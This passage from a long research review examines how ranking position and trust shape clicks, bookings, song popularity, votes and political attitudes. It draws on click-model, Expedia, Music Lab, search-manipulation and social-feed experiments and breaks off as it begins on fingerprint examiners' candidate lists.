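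In the fitted trust model, people who looked at a relevant result clicked it at nearly the same rate in all five slots. They clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top, particularly in Drive. Trust in the ranking seems to have raised clicks on poor results at the top more than it lowered clicks on good results further down. That agrees with the Waterloo eye-tracking study, in which people who looked properly at the one useful result usually clicked it wherever it was.

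The estimated chance that people examined a result fell less steeply with rank in the trust model than in the position-based model fitted to the same logs. Much of the apparent failure to read lower results could therefore have been people trusting those results less. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the gentler decline agrees better with eye-tracking evidence. It is also plausible for a small panel of five or six results that appears as people type. However, the panel disappears at the first click, so someone who clicked the first result could not also click the third. The formula has no term for this cascade effect, so some of it may be included in the estimate of trust.

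A deeper problem is that clicks alone cannot show how much of the position effect comes from looking and how much from trusting. In the worked example, half of people look at slot 4, and those who look click 90% of relevant items and 10% of irrelevant ones. If everyone looked but clicked only 45% of relevant items and 5% of irrelevant ones, every item in the slot would get the same number of clicks as before. Doubling *e*ₖ while halving *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ changes nothing that a log records. Random swaps do not help, because they too produce only clicks, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that swaps cannot supply the trust values. The nearly level rate for relevant results may therefore partly reflect the procedure's starting values.

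The ratio of *q*ₖ to *p*ₖ is more reliable because this kind of rescaling doesn't change it. The ratio was highest at the top, so the logs are some evidence that people were less discerning there, provided the model is otherwise about right.

The trust model predicted the following week's clicks better than the position-based model, by 3.2–4.8% on a standard measure of fit, but its practical benefit was small. In a live Gmail test with about 100 million queries for each version, the ranker trained with the trust correction raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33%, compared with a ranker trained on estimates from swaps. A ranker that used the position-based model and ordinary clicks gained 0.26%, with a margin of error of 0.40%. These results are too close to show that modelling trust caused the improvement.

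### Different explanations for the same clicks

Most logs come from systems that always rank results by estimated quality, so lower positions also tend to hold worse results. Suppose item A always appears in slot 1 and gets clicks in 40% of searches, while item B always appears in slot 2 and gets clicks in 10%. All three explanations in the table fit these figures exactly under the position-based model with *e*₁ = 1.

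| Explanation | *e*₂ | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Expected click rate if A moved to slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only place matters | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Place and content both matter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Only content matters | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% |

More data of the same kind would never decide between them. Showing A in slot 2 some of the time would.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses this problem for two-tower models, which companies including Airbnb and Yandex have used. One neural network scores an item on its content, and another scores the circumstances in which people saw it, such as its slot. Adding the scores gives the log-odds of a click, the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. After training, the company ranks items with the content network alone.

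Building on a proof by Chen and colleagues, Hager and colleagues show that items don't all have to appear in every slot, as long as the swaps link all the slots in a chain. If one item has appeared in slots 1 and 2, and another in slots 2 and 3, the model can compare slot 1 with slot 3. But if swaps link only slots 1 and 2, and separately slots 3 and 4, the model can't compare the slots in one pair with those in the other.

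Similar items can sometimes take the place of identical ones. If two items have nearly the same features but appear in different slots, and relevance changes smoothly with the features, the difference in their click rates comes mainly from position. Wang and colleagues used features this way to estimate how likely users are to look at each slot from ordinary email searches, in which the same message rarely comes up twice. The method gets weaker as the number of features grows, because fewer items are close matches. A large neural network can also break the smoothness assumption by assigning very different relevance to nearly identical items.

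Hager and colleagues tested this with a million simulated searches. When the model had the right form, it recovered the true effect of position from features alone, even though the ranking never varied. When the model was wrong, for instance because it lacked features the ranker had used, its estimates were inaccurate, and the error grew the more rigidly the ranker kept items in the same positions. Giving more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the error, but only if the ranking varied.

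This problem is especially severe for a system that writes new text for each request, because the same answer may never happen to appear in two different slots. But if the system has several answers ready and no strong reason to prefer one, it can show them in random order and record that order with almost no harm to the user.

Newer methods are designed to show how uncertain such estimates are. For each examination and relevance value, the model of Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis produces a range of possible values instead of a single figure. They present the ranges as a useful approximation, because in theory the training method tends towards single values. The model treats the values as independent, although in the table above a higher *e*₂ always means a lower relevance for B, so it can show that both are uncertain but not that knowing one would determine the other.

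In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) correct for position bias and trust bias together and measure how much of either still affects the learned scores. On a standard Yahoo dataset with both biases, their method scored 0.740 for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.715 for an earlier method. With position bias alone, it scored 0.756, only slightly above the best rival's 0.751. Tests like these measure how well a method corrects for biases that researchers built into the clicks, which may differ from real users' biases.

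Even a well-estimated *e*ₖ is an average over people who read differently. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for treating all the clicks in a log as if they came from one "average" user. Suppose half of searchers always read as far as slot 4 and the other half never do, and the item in that slot suits 60% of the thorough readers but only 20% of the hurried ones. It gets clicks in 30% of searches. Dividing by 0.5, the share of searchers who see it, gives a relevance of 0.6, which is correct for the thorough readers but too high for searchers as a whole, whose average is 0.4.

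## Randomised rankings in online shops and song charts

Click logs record which results people open, but seldom what they do next. Online shops also record purchases, so researchers can test whether an item's position still matters once someone has opened its page and read the details. Buyers also have more reason to look past the ranking than participants in a laboratory, because a poor booking costs far more than a poor click.

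### Hotels in random order

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. In roughly a third of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order instead of by estimated relevance. The average results page listed 27 hotels with details such as price, star rating and review score. Clicking on a hotel opened a page with more pictures and reviews.

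The table gives Ursu's estimates for the random lists, adjusted for differences between hotels, trips and destinations. Each figure is the percentage-point difference from hotels in 21st place or lower.

| Hotel's place | Chance that people opened it | Chance that they booked it after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 | +0.01 |
| 6–10 | +2.7 | −0.12 |
| 11–15 | +1.4 | −0.14 |
| 16–20 | +0.8 | −0.20 |

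People opened only about 4% of the hotels they saw listed, so 6.2 points is a large difference. An extra star raised a hotel's chance of being opened by 1.6 points, and a price $100 lower raised it by about 1.2. Moving a hotel from the bottom of the list into the top five raised its chance about as much as nearly four extra stars. The comparison is rough because Expedia randomised only the positions, and stars and prices may be correlated with other things travellers care about.

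None of the differences in booking is statistically significant. In the random lists, about 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimate for the top five places has a margin of error of just over half a percentage point. Hotels nearer the top still sold more rooms overall, but apparently only because more people opened their pages. In Expedia's usual order, hotels further down the list also got fewer bookings per click, because the better hotels were nearer the top.

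Ursu concludes that a low place raises a hotel's search cost, meaning the effort of reaching and opening it. The supporting model, which comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, assumes that a shopper sees every listing for free but pays a cost to open one:

cost of opening = exp(*k* + *δ* × place)

Here *k* sets the general level of effort and *δ* sets how fast it grows down the page. Each unopened hotel has a reservation value. If the shopper already had an option exactly this good, opening the hotel would be only just worth the effort. The shopper opens hotels in descending order of reservation value, stops once the best option so far beats all the remaining reservation values, and takes that option. A low place on the page reduces a hotel's reservation value, so fewer people open it, but does not affect the final choice among opened hotels.

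Ursu used this model to estimate the average cost of moving down one place at $2.64, then revised the estimate to $1.92 in the 2018 published version of *The Power of Rankings*. Earlier studies of hotel sites without random rankings produced estimates as high as $35.

### Other explanations for the Expedia result

Random order makes the hotels listed in each position alike on average, but the hotels people click on can still differ by position, and so can the people who click. Someone who scrolls to 25th place may be keener to book, and a hotel that far down probably has to look better to be worth clicking on. Either effect would raise bookings per click at the bottom of the list.

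Suppose that, for these reasons, people would book after 9% of clicks at the bottom of the list and 6% at the top. If trust in the ranking then raised the top figure to 9%, bookings per click would be the same in both places even though position had affected judgement. Ursu adjusts for the features shown on the listing but not for a traveller's patience or keenness, and only 7% of searches include more than one click, so the comparison is mostly between different people. Still, the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly throughout the list, so Ursu's simpler reading is more likely.

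Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit travellers who saw a poor random list and left without clicking. The dataset overrepresents searches that ended in a booking, which inflates the overall booking rate, though Ursu argues that this does not affect the comparison between positions.

It is harder to rule out that people opened the top hotels because they expected them to be better. Shoppers learn much more from a hotel's own page than from its rank, so this expectation could affect which hotels they open and then fade before they book. Ursu tested this using advertisements for unnamed, discounted hotels, which Expedia often put in fifth place, pushing the fifth-ranked hotel into sixth. That hotel was still fifth in Expedia's ranking, so Ursu reasons that shoppers' expectations of it should not have changed. Shoppers opened it 1.8 percentage points less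 often when it was in sixth place, or 2.1 points after adjustment for differences between hotels and trips.

This is fairly weak evidence against a role for beliefs. The unadjusted estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and shoppers may judge a hotel by where they see it, without working out its rank among the real hotels. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* presents experiments with real incentives in which products placed lower took more effort to consider and people also inferred quality from rank. Short-term shuffling alone cannot separate these explanations, because shoppers keep their usual beliefs about the order. The Expedia data therefore show convincingly that place affects which hotels people open, but not that effort is the only reason.

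### Paid places and near-ties

Search engines sell ad positions by auction, which makes the effect of position hard to measure. An advertiser's position depends on both its own bid and its rivals' bids, and rivals may bid less on days when shoppers are less interested. Even an advertiser that set its own bids at random would reach the top more often on those days.

Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, avoided this problem by using near-ties. The search engine ranks advertisements by a score that combines the bid with a measure of quality. If one advertisement scores 5.01 and the next 5.00, they are almost equally strong, but the first gets the higher position. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers is therefore close to swapping their positions at random, although it can't show how position affects advertisements that win easily.

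According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Narayanan works, moving from seventh to sixth position raised clicks by 19.5%, while moving from eighth to seventh made no difference. Position also mattered little for brands people already knew well. This fits the eye-tracking studies, in which rank seemed to matter most when snippets gave little information.

Research on paid listings tests trust more directly. *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?* compares the same product in the same position, once as an advertisement and once as an ordinary listing placed there by the shop's algorithm without payment. Near the top, shoppers preferred the ordinary listing and seemed to find it more credible. Lower down, they had no preference. If a high position only saved shoppers effort, the label should not have mattered. A general dislike of advertisements should have produced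 the same preference lower down.

But paid placement need not make a list worse for shoppers. Columbia Business School's *Online Shopping Insights* (2025) describes a field experiment by Abhishek, Jerath and Sharma, who found that both shoppers and retailers benefited when a marketplace included sponsored listings in its product searches. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (Lu, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) reports a large field experiment on a marketplace that tested a new method of ordering such listings. Both experiments tested a whole ranking policy, which moves many products at once, so neither isolates the effect of a single position as the Expedia data do.

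### Music Lab's parallel song charts

At Expedia, one traveller's click did not immediately change the random list that the next traveller saw. Bestseller lists and song charts, however, rank items by past choices, so an item's position affects how many people choose it, and those choices then affect its later position.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this feedback in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called Music Lab. It offered 48 songs by little-known bands that neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognised. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers. They could click a song to hear it, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free. On average they listened to fewer than four songs each, and half listened to no more than one.

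The website randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so researchers could compare eight histories with the same starting point, instead of the single history they can usually observe for a hit song.

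Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, everyone saw the songs in random order in a three-column grid, and people in the eight worlds also saw download counts. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column. People in the eight worlds saw them sorted from most to least downloaded, with counts, while the independent group saw them in random order.

They used two measures of the outcome, both calculated from each song's share of all the downloads in its world:

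- Inequality is the Gini coefficient, the average difference in share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song has nearly everything.
- Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results for both measures. The table shows unpredictability in percentage points.

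| | Independent group | Worlds with download counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Inequality, ranked list | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, random grid | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unpredictability, ranked list | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between two worlds is large. Quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by a song's share in the independent group, still affected how songs did. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

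The two versions also differed in their participants. About 36% were female in the first version and 74% in the second, where participants were also younger. But a difference in tastes is unlikely to explain why inequality increased much more with the ranked list, because inequality in the independent group was slightly lower in the second version than in the first.

A more serious limitation is that the ranked list changed both the layout and the order, and no world ranked songs by downloads while hiding the counts. Some of the extra inequality could come from people paying more attention to the counts when the list was in that order. *Estimating Position and Social Influence Effects in Online Search* addresses the same difficulty using a model of data from an experiment on a music platform. Popular items usually rank high, so the effects of position and social influence are hard to separate.

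Krumme and colleagues argue that a song's position and download count affected whether people tried it, but not whether they downloaded it after hearing it. That would match Ursu's finding about hotels. In the independent group that saw a single column, people were more likely to try songs at the top, and also the last song, than songs halfway down.

Their evidence is indirect. They simulated worlds in which each song's chance of being downloaded after a listen was the same as in the independent group, and position and counts affected only which songs people chose to hear. For the ranked list, the simulations produced an inequality of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, close to the real results. A model that also included some influence on the decision to download might fit equally well.

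### How a small early lead grows

Suppose two songs are equally good, and the one ranked first gets 60% of their combined downloads because more people try it. Song A happens to get the first download, so the chart puts it on top. If it stays there for the next 100 downloads, it gets about 60 of them and song B gets about 40, so A's lead grows from one download to about 21. If B had got the first download, B would probably be ahead instead. In a shuffled list without download counts, neither song would benefit from getting the first download.

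A chart uses only the order of the totals, so a lead of one download gets the same place as a lead of a thousand. This makes the first few choices unusually important. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the Music Lab design with language models, also measured this effect in the original human data. It correlated songs' shares among the first 30 participants in each world with their shares among later participants. The correlation was 0.32 with the random grid and 0.72 with the ranked list, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match.

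Thirty participants would have made only about 40 of the roughly 1,000 downloads in each ranked world. Yet those early downloads predicted later success better than the songs' popularity in the independent group did, which had a correlation of 0.56. With the random grid, popularity in the independent group was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74. Hashemi and colleagues suggest showing the download counts but listing the least popular songs first. Unpopular songs would then benefit from listeners' general preference for the top of the list, while songs with high counts would still benefit from listeners' preference for popular songs.

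A better song can overcome a bad start if its quality outweighs the advantage of the top place. In another invented example, 30% of people who hear song A download it, compared with 50% for song B, but A's early lead puts it in the top place.

| Share of listens going to the top song | A's downloads per 100 listens | B's downloads per 100 listens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 20 |
| 70% | 21 | 15 |

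In the first row B eventually overtakes A, while in the second A keeps pulling ahead. B's download rate is about 1.7 times A's (50/30), so B catches up only if A's place gets less than about 1.7 times as many listens as B's. That ratio of listens is 1.5 in the first row and 2.3 in the second. In this example, a modest increase in the position effect makes a temporary ranking mistake permanent.

### Whether good songs recover

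van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that early mistakes usually correct themselves. An inferior option keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. If 95% of early choosers picked it but only 55% of those who see that figure follow them, the lead shrinks, the next group sees a weaker signal, and the better option can catch up.

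To test this on the Music Lab data, van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' ranking in the independent group. The later half matched that ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the worlds with the random grid, and from 0.58 to 0.66 in those with the ranked list. In the remaining world, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led in every other world of that version.

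Random samples from the independent group provide a benchmark for how close the match could have been without influence from others. In the later half, this benchmark was 0.79 for the grid and 0.75 for the list. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. That is fair for the grid, where the match reached 0.77, but in the ranked worlds it was 0.66, still some way below the list's 0.75.

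*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a harsher test, in which Salganik and Watts reversed the song chart partway through, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest download count. For most songs, false popularity led to some real popularity. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, and found that the better song then regained ground in every pair. These findings are compatible, since false popularity can win a song extra downloads even as its lead shrinks. But recovery could be slow. Among later participants, the song that had been top before the swap beat the one that had been bottom by 99 downloads to 58 in one experimental world, but by only 75 to 74 in the other.

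Van de Rijt also ran longer trials with seven two-way choices, such as which of two pieces of music was better. The option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually won every time, even when the other option led at first. But with only two options, nobody had to search for the better one. Even in Music Lab, participants could reach all 48 songs by scrolling down one page. Recovery depends on some people trying the lower items, and in a shop with thousands of products, a good one that starts near the bottom may not get enough visitors to move up.

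## Search rankings, social feeds and changes of opinion

Hotel shoppers and Music Lab listeners were more likely to try items near the top of a list, but there is little evidence that an item's position made them like it more. People form opinions on politics or health, however, from several pages together. Someone who reads three pages praising a candidate and none criticising them may judge each page fairly and still come away with a one-sided view. A ranking could change what people believe just by changing what they read, and could change it further if people also gave a page more weight because it ranked high.

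### Election results in a different order

Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran the best-known experiments on this question. Epstein (2023) later reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, as part of testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on an imitation search engine, with 30 real search results over five pages, and voted again.

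The participants were Americans who knew little about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010. They could all open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard at the top and those most favourable to Abbott at the bottom. Another group saw the reverse, and the rest saw an order that favoured neither.

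Three of the experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people each, and a fourth took place online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth involved 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 general election, used the three leading candidates and had no neutral group. The table shows the votes in the American online experiment, which had 700 people in each group.

| Order of results | Gillard, before search | Gillard, after search | Abbott, before search | Abbott, after search |
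|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gillard | 317 | 489 | 383 | 211 |
| Favouring Abbott | 316 | 228 | 384 | 472 |
| Favouring neither | 333 | 377 | 367 | 323 |

Epstein and Robertson summarise such results with a measure they call vote manipulation power:

vote manipulation power = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

Here *x* is the number of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and *x*′ is the number who chose that candidate afterwards. In the table, *x* is 317 + 384 = 701 and *x*′ is 489 + 472 = 961, so the measure is 260/701, or 37.1%. The measure was 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% in the San Diego experiments and 10.6% in India.

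These percentages can be misread as the share of voters who changed their minds. The 260 extra votes came from 1,400 people, a net shift of 18.6% of voters, or half the published figure. Comparing the groups after the search gives a similar answer. Gillard got 54% of votes when the order was neutral, 70% when it favoured Gillard and 33% when it favoured Abbott. The order moved the vote by 16 to 21 percentage points, still a very large position effect after an average of about five minutes' research.

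In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the experiments' measure adds up the shifts towards every candidate, although a search engine could favour only one at a time. In India, the favoured candidates gained 29 votes out of 709, 16 out of 688 and 32 out of 753, so Zweig puts the real effect there at 2–4% of voters.

Zweig is right about how many people changed their minds, but the measure is more useful for predicting close elections than that number suggests. Epstein and Robertson use it to estimate how large a winning margin a biased ranking could overturn. Every voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. If undecided voters would otherwise split evenly between two candidates, moving 18.6% of them from one to the other creates a gap of about 37 points within that group. The calculation is more complicated with three candidates.

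Two larger figures from the paper deserve less confidence. Its abstract gives a shift of "20% or more". Zweig traces this to India, where Epstein and Robertson raised the result from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had turned away from the favoured candidate. Excluding these people was bound to make the effect look larger, though Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine could avoid showing them biased results. The often-quoted figure of 80% applies only to moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Epstein and Robertson compared many small groups, and some were likely to have extreme results by chance.

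The effect was probably smaller in India because voters there already knew more about the candidates. They rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, while the online American participants rated theirs at about 2. Within the American sample, vote manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. All the votes were hypothetical, and participants cast them straight after a single search. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may not last.

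### Noticing the bias, and warnings about it

Few participants seemed to notice that the results were slanted. In the American online experiment, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by swapping the results in third and 28th place, and 8.6% of people in the biased groups showed awareness of it. In India only 0.5% did. These figures probably underestimate awareness, because participants had to answer a vague question about whether anything had bothered them and then describe the bias in their own words.

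Noticing the bias didn't protect people from it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, a later experiment on the 2015 British election, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found a vote manipulation power of 67.9% among those who noticed the bias and 36.8% among the rest. The researchers offer no firm explanation, but people who read more may have both spotted the pattern and taken in more one-sided material. Those who noticed did click more on lower results, but the first 15 all favoured the same candidate, so the extra results they read often favoured that candidate too.

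That experiment mainly tested warnings. Epstein and colleagues divided 3,600 people into three sets of 1,200. Without a warning, vote manipulation power was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of the earlier study. A banner stating that the page favoured one candidate reduced it to 22.1%. Adding a label beside each result to show whom it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. With the labels, clicks and reading time also rose noticeably from the 16th result onwards, where the pages favouring the other candidate began.

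Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect, and they suggest that election searches might need an equal-time rule. Alternation is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds, because the alternating list was the experiment's neutral comparison and favoured no candidate for people to shift towards.

Epstein explains the effect as a form of trust bias. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to believe high-ranking results even when a question has no settled answer. *America's Digital Shield* mentions an experiment in which people first looked up simple facts, with the answers placed at random positions in the list. Biased political results then influenced them less. That fits the trust explanation, but searching for the answers may also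 have taught people to look further down the list, where they would find pages supporting the other side.

### Order or exposure

Two effects could have changed people's minds in these experiments. With an exposure effect, people adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they read. With an order effect, in the narrow sense, people give more weight to a page because it ranks higher. Both count as position effects here because both result from moving pages in the ranking, but only the order effect requires people to treat the same page differently depending on its rank.

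Epstein and Robertson could not separate the effect of the results' order from the effect of their content. Participants spent most of their time on the first page, where at least five of the six results favoured the same candidate, so they read mostly one side and read it first.

Later data from the same research programme suggest that what people read mattered a good deal. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a vote manipulation power of 44.1% among 208 people who saw only biased search results. Adding a box with a single direct answer raised it to 48.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who saw only search results, the average impression of the favoured candidate barely changed, from 7.1 to 6.9 out of 10, while the impression of the rival fell from 7.1 to 4.4. Participants seem to have reacted mainly to unfavourable things they read about the rival, rather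 than growing fonder of whoever came first.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to isolate the effect of order by balancing the viewpoints in a short list of search results. They chose five debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist and whether obesity is a disease, and recruited people with only mild views on them. Each of the 364 participants in the final sample saw ten results about one question, five supporting a claim and five opposing it, and had to spend at least two minutes with them. Participants rated their attitude on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the results.

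The lists had three levels of bias, ranging from little, where the two sides were mixed together, to extreme, where all five pages on one side came above all five on the other. At each level, half the lists favoured the supporting side and half the opposing side.

About 70% of participants changed their attitude by at least one point. The average change was 1.06 points and did not differ significantly between the levels of bias. In a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, the data were 8.56 times as likely if the level of bias made no difference as if it did. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects are unlikely to explain the shifts in earlier search experiments.

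This main test has a serious weakness because it measured how far each person's attitude moved but not in which direction. Someone who moved one point towards the side at the top counted the same as someone who moved one point away from it. Draws and colleagues ignored direction because half the lists favoured each side, so the changes might have cancelled out. They could have avoided that problem by counting changes towards the favoured side as positive and changes away from it as negative. The averages they report separately for each kind of list allow a rough check of the direction.

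| Bias in the order | Clicked pages that supported the claim: supporting side on top | Clicked pages that supported the claim: opposing side on top | Change in attitude: supporting side on top | Change in attitude: opposing side on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

Which side the list favoured made almost no difference when the bias was small, but the two groups ended 0.67 points apart when it was extreme. So the order probably influenced opinion, even in a balanced list. Draws and colleagues made this comparison and several others after seeing the data, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

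The order may have had this influence by affecting which pages participants opened. They opened only 2.3 pages on average, mostly from the top of the list, so a balanced list did not lead to balanced reading. Across all the lists, participants who opened a higher share of pages supporting a claim tended to become more supportive of it, with a correlation of 0.34. Because participants chose what to open, this correlation does not prove that the pages changed their views. However, people who already leaned towards a claim were no more likely to open pages supporting it, so their earlier views are less likely to explain the correlation.

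The best check for an order effect beyond what people read compares those who read equally from both sides. Among these 77 people, those who saw the supporting side on top changed their attitudes no differently from those who saw the opposing side on top. With so few people, the comparison would probably have detected only a difference of about 0.9 points or more, so a moderate order effect is still possible. The most plausible interpretation of both sets of experiments is that ranking changes opinions mainly by changing what people read. It is still unclear whether ranking also changes how much weight they give to each page.

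### Lists of viewpoints from AI systems

The same distinction matters when an AI system lists viewpoints. Suppose a user asks for the arguments about a new tax, and the system gives three in favour and then three against. If order affects opinions only by changing what people read, a user who reads all six should end up with the same view whichever side comes first. The designer then needs to make sure that people read both sides, perhaps by keeping the list short or alternating the arguments. If people also give extra weight to what comes first, even those who read everything will lean towards the side at the top. The designer could vary the order between users so that neither side gains overall, but each user would still see one side first.

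Draws and colleagues argue that, when measuring bias in search results, if the concern is exposure, a ranking needs to be balanced only over the portion that people usually read. For an AI answer, that portion might be a few lines or the whole reply.

Unlike the search engines in these experiments, which reordered a fixed set of pages, a language model also selects and words the arguments. Testers who shuffled the list would learn whether order mattered, but not whether the system had left out the best argument on one side. If they only counted the arguments on each side, they might miss that most users stop reading after the second argument. Separating the effects of order and content therefore requires a record of what people read as well as what the system showed them.

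### Feeds, where order decides what people see

Unlike a page of search results, a social media feed keeps loading posts as long as someone scrolls. Few people will reach a post that an algorithm has moved far down, so reordering a feed also changes what people see. Even so, experiments differ in whether the researchers only reordered posts that a user would have received anyway or also changed which posts were available.

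In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of change on X, formerly Twitter. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. It lasted ten days in summer 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which flagged political posts combining several kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension rearranged the feeds of randomly chosen participants.

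One part of the experiment, with 727 people, changed only the order of posts, and the extension moved flagged posts further down. "We didn't remove anything," co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News. Even so, participants saw 91% fewer flagged posts than the comparison group. By the end, they felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be very small.

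For the remaining 529 people, Piccardi and colleagues changed the content too, using the extension to insert flagged posts from other participants' feeds, an average of about 11 a day each. Exposure to these posts rose by 23%, and feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees (confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that each of these effects is about as large as three years' change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension moved flagged posts down, and more when it inserted them, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

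Moving the flagged posts down probably changed people's opinions because other posts replaced them in the part of the feed people read. The experiment is good evidence that exposure affects feelings, but it can't show whether a hostile post has more influence when it appears first on the screen than when it appears fifth.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election and stopped ranking their feeds by predicted interest. For three months, these users saw the newest posts first. They spent substantially less time on the platforms. Political and untrustworthy content increased in their feeds on both platforms, while uncivil content decreased on Facebook. The new order did not significantly change how polarised the users were, how much they knew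 about politics or their other main political attitudes.

Order could still influence opinion despite this result. Some of the changes in content could have offset one another, and people who spend less time on a platform have less opportunity to be influenced by it. Participants had also used algorithmically ranked feeds before the experiment. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that switching the algorithm off could not show whether it had already affected them.

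In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some had been using the other kind of feed until then, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

Switching on X's "For You" algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right* reports that they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans favour. Their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump also shifted. In an interview for PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers put the effects on opinions at about 0.08 to 0.12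 standard deviations. They call these effects small but note that they appeared after only seven weeks. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This agrees with the findings from Facebook and Instagram, where researchers tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off.

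The X experiment changed content as well as order. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer from traditional news organisations, so the shift in opinion can't be attributed to order alone. It also led people to follow new accounts. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this as the reason switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects. People kept following those accounts, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds.

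## Experts who check a machine's ranked candidates

Fingerprint examiners and doctors work on questions that have correct answers. If an examiner identifies a print at the top of a list but rules out the same print at the bottom, one of those conclusions is wrong, whereas a voter who switches sides after reading a slanted page of results has not necessarily made a mistake. Experts also have more reason than shoppers to read the whole list carefully, since a mistake can put the wrong person in prison or leave a disease untreated. But they often can't check a conclusion quickly, the way a software developer can by running suggested code.

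### Moving the matching fingerprint

Police use an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to find out who left a print at a crime scene. It searches a database for similar prints and lists them by similarity score, closest first. Examiners then compare the candidates, typically the top 10 to 20, with the crime-scene print themselves (Gibb and Riemen, 2023, *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*). For each candidate, they can conclude that the same finger left both prints (identification), that different fingers did (exclusion), or that they cannot tell (inconclusive).

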